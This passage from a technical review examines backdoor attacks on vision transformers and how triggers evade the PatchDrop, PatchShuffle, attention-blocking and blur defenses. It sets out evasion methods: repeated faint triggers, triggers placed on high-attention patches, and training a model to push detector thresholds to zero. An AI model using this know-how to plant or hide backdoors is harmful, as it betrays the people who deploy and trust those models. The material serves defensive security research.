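The same researchers ran the detector of Doan and colleagues, with both PatchDrop and PatchShuffle, on all four data sets. Each entry gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate, in percent.

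| Copies of the trigger | ImageNet subset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, same patch | 31.40 / 9.20 | 8.80 / 15.20 | 73.40 / 11.00 | 0.00 / 9.00 |
| One, random patch | 23.20 / 10.00 | 10.60 / 6.40 | 54.00 / 8.00 | 0.00 / 8.80 |
| Ten, same patches | 1.80 / 9.40 | 0.20 / 10.60 | 4.00 / 10.40 | 0.00 / 6.80 |
| Twenty, random patches | 2.20 / 9.60 | 0.20 / 11.40 | 3.00 / 9.60 | 0.00 / 10.40 |

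Repeating the trigger reduced detection most clearly on CIFAR-10, where the detector caught 73.40% of images with one copy in a fixed patch and 4.00% of images with ten copies. On CIFAR-100, it missed every image with a single copy, so repetition could not lower detection further. On ImageNet, the single-copy results were close to chance.

The false-alarm rates on ImageNet range from 6.4% to 15.2%, although the number of trigger copies cannot affect results on clean images. Differences of a few points between detection rates therefore mean little, but the fall from 73.40% to 4.00% is far too large to be noise.

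### Why PatchShuffle misses such a stable trigger

PatchShuffle flags images whose labels change too rarely when their patches are shuffled, so images with twenty copies of the trigger should be easy to detect. On the ImageNet subset, such images got the target label in 96.60% of cases after shuffling, so their labels changed in only about 3.4% of trials on average. At most 14% of them can therefore have changed labels in a quarter of the trials or more. A threshold k_s set at a quarter of the trials would have flagged at least 86% of the triggered images, but the detector flagged 2.20%.

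The most likely explanation is that k_s was zero, which disables PatchShuffle, as probably happened in the DBIA test. *PASTA* does not report its thresholds, so this is an inference. But the model still classified about 71% of clean images from the subset correctly after shuffling. More than a tenth of the clean images could therefore easily have kept their label in every trial, which is enough to make k_s zero. The false-alarm rates, mostly near 10%, also fit this explanation.

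If this is right, the evasion depends on a weak setting of PatchShuffle as well as on repeating the trigger. A more thorough shuffle of patch-sized pieces, the setting that worked best for Doan and colleagues, might raise k_s above zero. Repeated triggers would then resemble the image-wide triggers that PatchShuffle catches best, and each additional copy would make them easier to detect. The attacker could still rely on clean images that shuffling barely affects, which seem to be common when a dataset has only a few easily distinguished classes. No published work has tested a repeated trigger against a PatchShuffle threshold known to work.

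### Blocking one location

Repeating the trigger also defeats heatmap-guided blocking, because the 30×30-pixel blocking square can completely cover only one 16×16 patch. If the trigger appears in ten patches, at least nine remain fully or partly visible.

*PASTA* reports attack success after blocking for one copy and for ten.

| Copies of the trigger | ImageNet subset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
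|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, same patch | 57.40% | 96.52% | 61.48% | 55.59% |
| One, random patch | 47.40% | 90.25% | 40.20% | 40.88% |
| Ten, same patches | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.99% |

Blocking also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.59% to 73.93%. Since the black square disturbed so many clean images, some of the drop in attack success for single copies of the trigger may come from this disturbance rather than from covering the trigger.

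A defender could cover several regions instead of one, but would have to know how many copies of the trigger to expect. Each additional covered region hides more of the real object.

### Blurring the whole image

Repeated copies of the trigger protect an attacker against defenses that disturb only some parts of the image. Disturbing every copy is a better defense. *PASTA* tests this in its appendix with a Gaussian filter, which blurs fine detail by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The table gives attack success in percent after filtering with a small window and a larger one.

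| Copies of the trigger | Subset, 3×3 | Subset, 5×5 | CIFAR-10, 3×3 | CIFAR-10, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, same patch | 62.30 | 1.17 | 91.21 | 27.53 |
| One, random patch | 34.38 | 0.78 | 78.32 | 18.16 |
| Ten, same patches | 100.00 | 4.49 | 100.00 | 82.22 |
| Ten, random patches | 99.21 | 3.32 | 99.80 | 61.32 |
| Twenty, random patches | 99.21 | 5.66 | 100.00 | 67.57 |

The 5×5 filter nearly eliminates the backdoor on the ImageNet subset, however many copies of the trigger there are. Clean accuracy changed by less than two points in every test, while blocking lowered it far more. The smaller filter does not work against ten copies on either data set.

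Blurring works because copies of the trigger in the same image tend to fail together. If each copy had an independent 18.16% chance of surviving the 5×5 filter on CIFAR-10, at least one of ten would survive in about 87% of images. The measured rate for ten random copies was 61.32%, and using twenty raised it by only six points.

The reason the filter does so much worse on CIFAR-10 is less clear. Those images are only 32 pixels wide and look smooth after enlargement, which may make even a blurred remnant of the trigger stand out. The models may also differ. On the ImageNet subset, the models in the filtering test classified only 80% to 86% of clean images correctly before any filtering, while the main experiments report 96.00%. The filter's near-total success there may not carry over to a better-trained model.

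Blurring should also do little against a bold trigger, such as a high-contrast square that fills a patch. Ten bold squares would be obvious to a person, but many systems classify images that nobody looks at. Ten faint copies are much harder to see. The researchers measured visibility only for a single copy, but the copies occupy separate pixels, so the total change grows with the square root of their number. By that calculation, ten copies change an image in the subset about a sixth as much as one BadNets square.

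### What the attacker has to control

The attacker in *PASTA* trains and supplies the finished model, and is therefore stronger than the one Doan and colleagues assumed. The results for repeated faint triggers thus apply most directly to downloaded models.

An attacker who can only poison data may still partly evade these defenses. The first experiments in *PASTA* used ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned images with random pixels in a single patch, and the trigger that replaced a patch worked almost everywhere in the image. If a model learns such a trigger from poisoned data, the attacker can add any number of copies at test time without further changes to training. *PASTA* did not test this simpler attack, with several copies, against PatchDrop or PatchShuffle.

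The attacker's control over training matters more once the defender adds a filter. Li and colleagues made their backdoor survive flipping and shrinking by applying those changes to the poisoned images during training. An attacker who expects a blur could presumably train with blurred triggers too, and *PASTA* does not test its filter against that attack.

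## Evasion by spreading one trigger across patches or following the model's attention

A single large trigger can survive PatchDrop without separate copies, as long as the backdoor still works when part of the pattern is missing. Several attacks on vision transformers use triggers that span multiple patches, either as a conspicuous block or as faint changes to the patches the model attends to most. These attacks evade PatchDrop and PatchShuffle in most published tests, though the detector's thresholds explain a good part of their success.

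### Triggers with and without spare parts

If a trigger covers four squares of the defender's 8×8 grid and PatchDrop removes six squares per trial, the chance that a trial disables the backdoor depends on how many of the four squares the backdoor needs.

| Squares needed | Chance per trial that too few remain |
|---|---|
| All four | 33.2% |
| Any three | 4.1% |
| Any two | 0.18% |
| Any one | 0.002% |

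A trigger that fits in a single square fails in 9.4% of trials, so a four-square trigger is harder to detect even if it can lose only one square and still work.

Attackers do not always choose how much of the trigger a backdoor needs. Poisoned training images normally show the complete trigger, but ordinary training does not force the model to check all of it, so the model may learn to respond to one bright corner or to any sizeable piece. Shen and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by setting the weights directly to implement their two-of-three rule. If the backdoor is learned instead, testing is needed to find which parts of the trigger activate it.

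### What would pass both tests

A triggered image passes PatchDrop unless its label changes more often than those of nearly all clean images. It passes PatchShuffle only if its label changes at least as often as those of the most stable tenth of clean images. The ideal trigger would therefore survive dropping and fail under shuffling about as often as ordinary image content does.

A trigger that puts a little evidence in every patch, as a reflection does, gets past patch dropping but is exposed to PatchShuffle. To evade both, a trigger needs evidence that is spread across patches and depends on its position. The left-to-right change in brightness considered earlier would meet both conditions, as would a large trigger whose parts each work only in their own place.

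The second requirement is not very strict. If the shuffle threshold k_s is 8 out of 20 trials, a trigger can survive 12 shuffles and still pass. If k_s is 0, PatchShuffle flags nothing, so the trigger only has to survive dropping.

### DBIA and WaNet in the 2026 tests

*PASTA* includes tests of two triggers that span multiple patches, DBIA's 48×48-pixel block and TrojViT's optimized trigger, and of WaNet's image-wide warp. The table gives percentages for the ten-class ImageNet subset before any disturbance, after dropping patches and after shuffling them.

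| Attack | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DBIA | 100.00 / 96.40 / 99.60 | 95.40 / 75.20 / 69.20 |
| TrojViT | 99.60 / 74.00 / 93.20 | 96.40 / 72.60 / 61.00 |
| WaNet | 92.40 / 92.20 / 83.20 | 92.80 / 71.00 / 61.20 |

The full detector caught none of the DBIA images on any of the four data sets. It caught 4.40% of the WaNet images on the subset and 0.20% to 0.60% on the other three, while flagging 7% to 11% of clean images.

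DBIA's trigger block fills nine of the model's patches if it lines up with them. If the researchers dropped about half of the patches, as their other figures suggest, all nine survive in only 0.1% of images. The attack still succeeded on 96.40%, so the backdoor must work with most of its trigger missing. A backdoor that needs any two of the nine patches would fail on about 2% of images, and one that needs any three would fail on about 9.5%. The measured failure rate, excluding images already in the target class, falls between these at about 4%.

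The result after shuffling is harder to interpret. When the researchers moved the whole block to other positions on the subset, it succeeded on an average of only 13.51% of images, barely above the 10% that belong to the target class anyway. A trigger this dependent on position should fail after shuffling. But the shuffling seems to have moved only about half of the patches, so several of the nine trigger patches probably stayed in place, and two or three are enough to activate the backdoor. A complete reordering would leave a given patch in place once in 196 trials, and the backdoor should fail nearly every time. DBIA may therefore come close to the ideal trigger described above, one that still works after patch dropping but fails after a thorough shuffle. Nobody has published a test with a complete shuffle. On CIFAR-100 the moved block still succeeded on 51.27% of images, so the prediction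 is weaker there.

WaNet meets only the first requirement. Dropping patches lowered its attack success by 0.2 points and clean accuracy by almost 22, so PatchDrop has no usable signal. Shuffling patches lowered attack success by 9 points and clean accuracy by 32, a gap PatchShuffle should exploit. The detector still missed nearly all WaNet images, which suggests that k_s was at or near zero and is weak evidence about the warp.

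Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) got a very different result for DBIA in *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*. After they applied the defense of Doan and colleagues, DBIA's success rate was 59.42% on ImageNette, which also consists of ten ImageNet classes, and between 50.50% and 60.81% on five other data sets. Clean accuracy on ImageNette was 85.03%, so either the disturbance was mild or the figures describe images that the detector let through. Gong and colleagues do not report detection or false-alarm rates, and the conflict with the 96.40% and 99.60% in *PASTA* remains unexplained.

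### Hiding where the model already looks

DBIA and BadViT optimize a trigger to attract attention, which makes it stand out in an attention map. *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) instead introduces AIBA, an attack that finds the 24 of 196 patches in each image that already receive the most attention. It adds a faint pattern to them, changing no pixel by more than 4 of 255 brightness steps. The attacker optimizes the pattern only to produce the target class. The attention map barely changes because the model already attends to these patches.

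On ImageNet, AIBA succeeded on 99.97% of images with a base-size DeiT, and clean accuracy fell only from 81.80% to 81.54%. The measured change in the attention map was 0.078, compared with 0.399 to 0.503 for TrojViT, BadViT and DBIA. But older attacks also scored low, with 0.091 for a plain BadNets square and 0.011 for WaNet, so the measure separates attacks that target attention from those that do not.

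AIBA also adds the same patch-sized pattern to all 24 patches, so it is in effect a repeated trigger whose positions vary with the image. Versions that altered only four patches still succeeded 99.76% of the time.

Wang and colleagues ran PatchDrop and PatchShuffle with 100 trials each, at four levels of disturbance. Their table is the only one in these attack papers that gives the thresholds.

| Patches disturbed | k_d | k_s | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
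|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0 | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 37 | 0 | 3.8% | 10.8% |
| 40% | 57 | 0 | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| 80% | 69 | 0 | 1.7% | 9.0% |

The k_s column shows that even with 80% of the patches shuffled, at least about a tenth of the clean images kept their label in all 100 trials, so PatchShuffle could not flag anything. The results in *PASTA* only allow one to infer this. Wang and colleagues concluded that PatchShuffle did not work as expected and analyzed only PatchDrop. The result is evidence against the idea that a more thorough shuffle would repair the test, at least on models and images like these.

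The first three rows are weak evidence about AIBA, because a trigger confined to a single patch would have passed too. Such a trigger fails only when that patch is dropped, so it would change the label in about 10, 20 and 40 of the 100 trials, well under the thresholds of 20, 37 and 57.

In the last row, 80% of the patches are gone, so a one-patch trigger would fail in about 80 trials. That is above the threshold of 69, and PatchDrop would catch it almost every time, but it caught only 1.7% of the AIBA images. If PatchDrop removed the model's own patches, all 24 altered ones would disappear together in only about 0.3% of trials, and about five would remain on average. Wang and colleagues instead argue that the pattern gradually becomes a feature of the target class and sits naturally in the key regions of the image, so triggered images are no more sensitive to dropping than clean ones. Both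 explanations may be true, but the number of altered patches is enough by itself to explain the result.

At every level, PatchDrop flagged triggered images less often than clean ones, so the triggered images' labels were unusually stable. A defender could in principle treat a very low drop count as suspicious when most of the image is missing. Whether this would help depends on how many clean images are just as stable, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

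### Following attention does not hide a trigger from blocking

Heatmap-guided blocking covers the part of the image that mattered most for the label. AIBA puts its pattern exactly there, so one would expect blocking to find it. To test the defense fairly, Wang and colleagues extended it from one location to the N patches with the highest attention.

| Patches masked | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
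| Attack success | 99.97% | 99.93% | 99.80% | 99.26% | 85.18% |
| Clean accuracy | 81.54% | 81.50% | 81.35% | 81.02% | 77.53% |

They attribute the failure to attention maps that look alike with and without the trigger. I think the better explanation is again the number of altered patches. Even if all 16 masks land on patches that AIBA chose, eight of those patches remain, which is apparently enough for the attack to work in most images.

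The last column is also less discouraging than Wang and colleagues suggest. They describe the loss of clean accuracy as proportional to the loss of attack success, but success fell by 15 points and accuracy by 4. They stopped at 16 masks, although the trigger occupies 24 patches. Masking 24 or 30 might break the attack, but it would reduce clean accuracy by an unknown and probably large amount, because those patches contain the object.

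Gong and colleagues use a similar idea. Their attack chooses the trigger's shape and place from the pixels that matter most to the model, then optimizes the trigger and model together. The patch defense reduced the attack's success rate on six data sets from 84.50–99.86% to 72.00–90.67%. The researchers suggest that the defender cannot drop or shuffle many patches without hurting clean accuracy.

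### Clean-label triggers that align attention

An attacker who supplies only training data cannot reshape the model as AIBA does. *MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, presents an attack for this weaker attacker. Like ReFool, it leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct.

The attacker first optimizes a trigger on a substitute model to make the last attention layer respond to a triggered picture as it does to a genuine picture of the target class. The optimization also aims to raise the importance of an area around the trigger, up to three times the trigger's size, and lower it everywhere else. The attacker then splits the trigger into eight partial versions, each with one part fairly visible and the rest almost transparent, and creates the poisoned pictures using the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack's method. Any of the eight versions can later activate the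 backdoor.

On a DeiT model, the attack succeeded on about 96% of images from the chosen source class on each of four data sets. This required a lot of poisoned training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 77.93% of the time with 2% of the training images poisoned and 94.46% with 10% poisoned.

The defense of Doan and colleagues did not help much. Attack success went from 94.99% to 96.05% on CIFAR-10, from 91.00% to 81.34% on GTSRB, from 97.00% to 100% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.02% to 94.89% on TinyImageNet. Success cannot rise if flagged images count as failures, so these rates must describe either the disturbed images or the images that passed the detector. Accuracy on clean images of the source class fell from 91.11% to 77.23% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.06% to 68.01% on TinyImageNet. If the rates describe disturbed images, then clean images lost their labels while triggered ones kept theirs,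 which is the difference PatchShuffle measures. The paper reports neither counts nor thresholds, so it is unclear whether the detector would have missed these images.

Heatmap-guided blocking did better, lowering attack success to 75.00% on CIFAR-10, 80.01% on CIFAR-100 and 70.73% on TinyImageNet. Gong and colleagues attribute the remaining success to the second aim of their optimization, which spreads importance around the trigger so that the black square often lands beside it. This is plausible, but the clean accuracy they report on these data sets is identical to two decimals before and after blocking. Blacking out a square in every image should change at least a few predictions, so they may have blocked only triggered images.

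The results for WaNet, their baseline, are another reason for caution. It succeeded on only 4.64% to 19.67% of images in their main comparison, while Doan and colleagues and *PASTA* both found success rates above 92%. At least one of these WaNet implementations does not work as intended, and the same could be true of their implementation of the defense.

### Eroding the image

Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion*, argue that triggers confined to a few patches are vulnerable because a defender can discard the patches with the most attention. Their trigger instead alters the 40% of pixels where the attention gradient is highest, using erosion, which replaces each pixel with the darkest value in its small neighborhood and slightly thickens dark details. The attacker blends the result with the original image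 and adds a small constant signal. The attack succeeded between 95.13% and 99.85% of the time on three data sets and three models.

Guo and colleagues measure attack success, clean accuracy and visibility, so their case against patch-based defenses rests on the attack's design rather than on tests of those defenses. The argument is sound for dropping, since removing a tenth of the patches leaves about nine tenths of the altered pixels. It is weaker for shuffling, because erosion and a constant offset are both visible inside a single patch and so should survive being moved, as a reflection does.

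One of their own experiments also supports this. Eroding random pixels worked better than eroding pixels chosen by the attention gradient, both with erosion alone (78.01% against 70.29%) and after they added the constant signal (91.57% against 89.26%). The attention gradient did better only in the full method, by about four points. If the location of the change matters so little, the model has probably learned a local signal, and a PatchShuffle threshold above zero might well catch it.

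### How adaptive the attacks are

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it must evade. By that definition, the published attacks are at most partly adaptive, and some are not adaptive at all.

| Attack | What the attacker optimizes | Relation to the patch tests |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | the model, also trained to ignore other warps | older than the tests |
| DBIA | a trigger that draws attention | older than the tests |
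| MEGATRON | target-like attention, importance around the trigger | assumes that the attacker does not know the defense |
| AIBA | the target label, within a pixel limit | designed against attention-based detection |
| *PASTA* | the target label, small changes in pixels and attention | adds copies at test time to evade defenses |

None of these attacks optimizes against the flip counts. WaNet and DBIA date from 2021, before Doan and colleagues released their defense in June 2022, so they evade it by accident. MEGATRON assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the defense.

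Blocking looks for abnormal attention, but PatchDrop and PatchShuffle use only the model's predicted labels, so a natural-looking attention map does not directly protect an attack against them. Wang and colleagues had these patch tests in mind, but they describe all three defenses as methods that look for abnormal attention.

*PASTA* uses several copies of the trigger specifically to get past defenses, which makes its attack the most adaptive of the five. (The paper also calls its training "adaptive", but there the word means that the trigger and model adjust to each other in small steps.) Even so, its training objective does not account for patch dropping or shuffling.

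An attacker who controls training could go further and train the model to withstand the disturbances, much as Nguyen and Tran trained theirs on random warps to pass Neural Cleanse. The attacker might also target the thresholds, since training the model to keep its labels on shuffled clean images would push k_s to zero and disable PatchShuffle. The published detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how the detector would do against an attacker trying to evade it, and it would presumably do worse.

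### Defenders' replies

Countermeasures are still limited. Gong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, comparing the internal features of collected training images with those of known clean ones, possibly with an autoencoder, and raising an alarm if they differ. They note that without a large clean set, this method would reject many harmless images. Blurring, which weakened the faint trigger in *PASTA*, might also damage AIBA's similarly faint pattern, but it would have less effect on a bold block like DBIA's.

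Karayalçin and colleagues note that defenses that work well for convolutional networks lose much of their performance on vision transformers, so older defenses are not a safe fallback. Neural Cleanse is a partial exception. It reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and gives the model an anomaly score, where a score above 2 is suspicious. On small vision transformers, *PASTA* reports scores of 7.05 for BadNets, 6.13 for BadViT and 3.53 for the hidden trigger of Subramanya and colleagues. TrojViT scored just under the threshold at 1.97, and DBIA and WaNet also scored below 2. Neural Cleanse therefore detects some local triggers that the patch tests miss, but it fails to detect the two attacks in this section that were not designed to evade those tests.
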